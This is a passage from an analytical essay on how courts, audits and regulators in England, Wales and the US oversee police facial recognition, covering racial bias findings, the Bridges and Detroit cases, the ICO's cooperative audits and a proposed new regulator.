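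This selection also makes lawsuits poor evidence about racial bias. Most of the early American plaintiffs were Black, which fits the laboratory findings. But all nine pictures that Detroit police searched in 2025 showed Black men or boys. Even unbiased software would mostly have picked out Black people in those searches, and so produced mostly Black plaintiffs. A count of plaintiffs reflects both the software's errors and police decisions about whom to search for and which suspects to arrest.

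Cost also limits who can sue, and in England a losing claimant may have to pay the other side's costs as well. Liberty supported Bridges, Big Brother Watch's director joined Thompson's case, and the ACLU represented Williams. Marc Galanter's *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes people who go to court once from organisations that do so repeatedly, which can settle the cases likely to set bad precedents and fight those they expect to win. Detroit settled with Williams and Oliver, and the officer in Woodruff's case won. This pattern fits Galanter's argument, although nobody has shown that the city planned it.

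The rules on who may sue can ease the problem. Bridges did not have to show that anyone had misidentified him, and the association that sued Buenos Aires did not need an injured person. Campaign groups can also choose a claimant whose case raises a wider issue, though they may prefer a claimant with a sympathetic story to one with a typical experience.

Audits and regulators have selection problems too. Developers choose whether to submit software to NIST. The ICO needed the forces' consent for its Welsh audit and for the audit reported in *West Yorkshire Police* (2026). By March 2026, at least 13 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's research office. While nobody told the regulator about the database bias, it also had no better chance of acting on it than an ordinary claimant did.

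### From a duty to check to a test

Critics argue that courts examine paperwork because they are not equipped to examine accuracy, and two British cases support this argument. The Court of Appeal would not settle the experts' disagreement in *Bridges*, and the High Court refused the expert reports on London's hotspots. No judge in either case decided what error rate would be too high.

A ruling about process can lead to evidence about accuracy. After the Court of Appeal enforced the equality duty in *Bridges*, the police commissioned a test. The National Physical Laboratory later adapted the test's method for the national database and found far worse problems there than anyone had proved in Cardiff.

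Bridges deserves only part of the credit for this. The Home Office says it commissioned the database test alongside plans for many more searches, and NIST had already shown in 2019 why police ought to check. But the Home Office cites the public sector equality duty when explaining its response to the results. Because judges enforce that duty, it gives officials a reason to pay for a test even when they would rather not know the results.

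The weakness of the equality duty is that it does not tell officials what to do once they know about a bias. A force can test its software, find a bias and decide, after proper consideration, to carry on. The police chiefs who restored the lower threshold at least knew about the trade-off. A judge might still find that they had not properly considered the duty, or that the resulting discrimination was unlawful, but would need the internal documents to decide.

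Such a claim could be difficult because the three-month limit for judicial review runs from the date of the decision. The council reversed its order in late 2024 and the public learned about it in December 2025, so the ordinary deadline passed while almost nobody outside the police and the government knew about the decision. A claimant could argue that each day's use was a continuing breach or ask the judge for more time.

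### Measuring without power, and power without use

The database test is the best evidence that audits cannot compel anyone to act. The laboratory identified a serious problem, and the police adopted a setting that largely solved it but changed their minds within weeks. The laboratory had no power to object. Detroit's internal audit of old arrests had a similar weakness, since the department did not have to publish the findings.

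Publicity can sometimes get companies to fix faults without legal compulsion. In *Actionable Auditing*, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2019) retested three companies whose software for guessing a person's sex had done badly in an earlier public audit. All three had reduced their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women, for whom error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the earlier audit had not named did much worse. This is encouraging, but the three retested companies had reputations to protect with many customers. The supplier of a police database has one main customer, which in this case kept the results to itself for more than a year.

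Regulators have the opposite problem, because they have powers they seldom use against the police. ICO (2026), the regulator's account to the government of its work on facial recognition, mainly lists guidance, checklists, audits and contributions to codes, along with its case against Clearview, a private company. By March 2026, the ICO's public response to the database bias was an "ongoing dialogue" with the Home Office.

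The ICO defends audits by agreement as a constructive process, with some justification. Forces that volunteer are more likely to show auditors their problems, and they accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part. A regulator that fought every force in court would also get through far fewer of them. But cooperation did not get the ICO the document it most needed. The enforcement notice over Auror shows that the ICO will use its powers against the police, but that notice concerned uploads about 179 people, where the breach was easy to prove. The ICO did not use those powers over a search tool that was much more likely to return the wrong person if the suspect was Black, which was a more important case but would have been harder to win.

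Oversight by regulators also depends on their posts being filled. The office of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner had no biometrics commissioner for just under a year until November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, and its surveillance camera role was vacant for longer. During part of that period, police chiefs were deciding how to respond to the database bias.

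The Home Office says the government now plans to combine the existing oversight roles in a new regulator with powers to monitor forces and enforce standards. It would also require independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, the regulator could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. A case would then not depend on an injured person who could afford to sue, and a judge would still decide whether the regulator had gone too far.

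PROBabLE Futures (2026), from Northumbria University, argues that a government committed to independent regulation must accept that the regulator will forbid some uses. That is the right standard for the new body, but it will also need prompt access to test results. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has asked the government to consider how it will keep regulators informed of "any knowledge of risks of bias". In 2024 the watchdog did not know about the test, so the power to seek an injunction would have been useless to it. A legal duty to send the watchdog every test result as soon as the police received it would have changed what happened.
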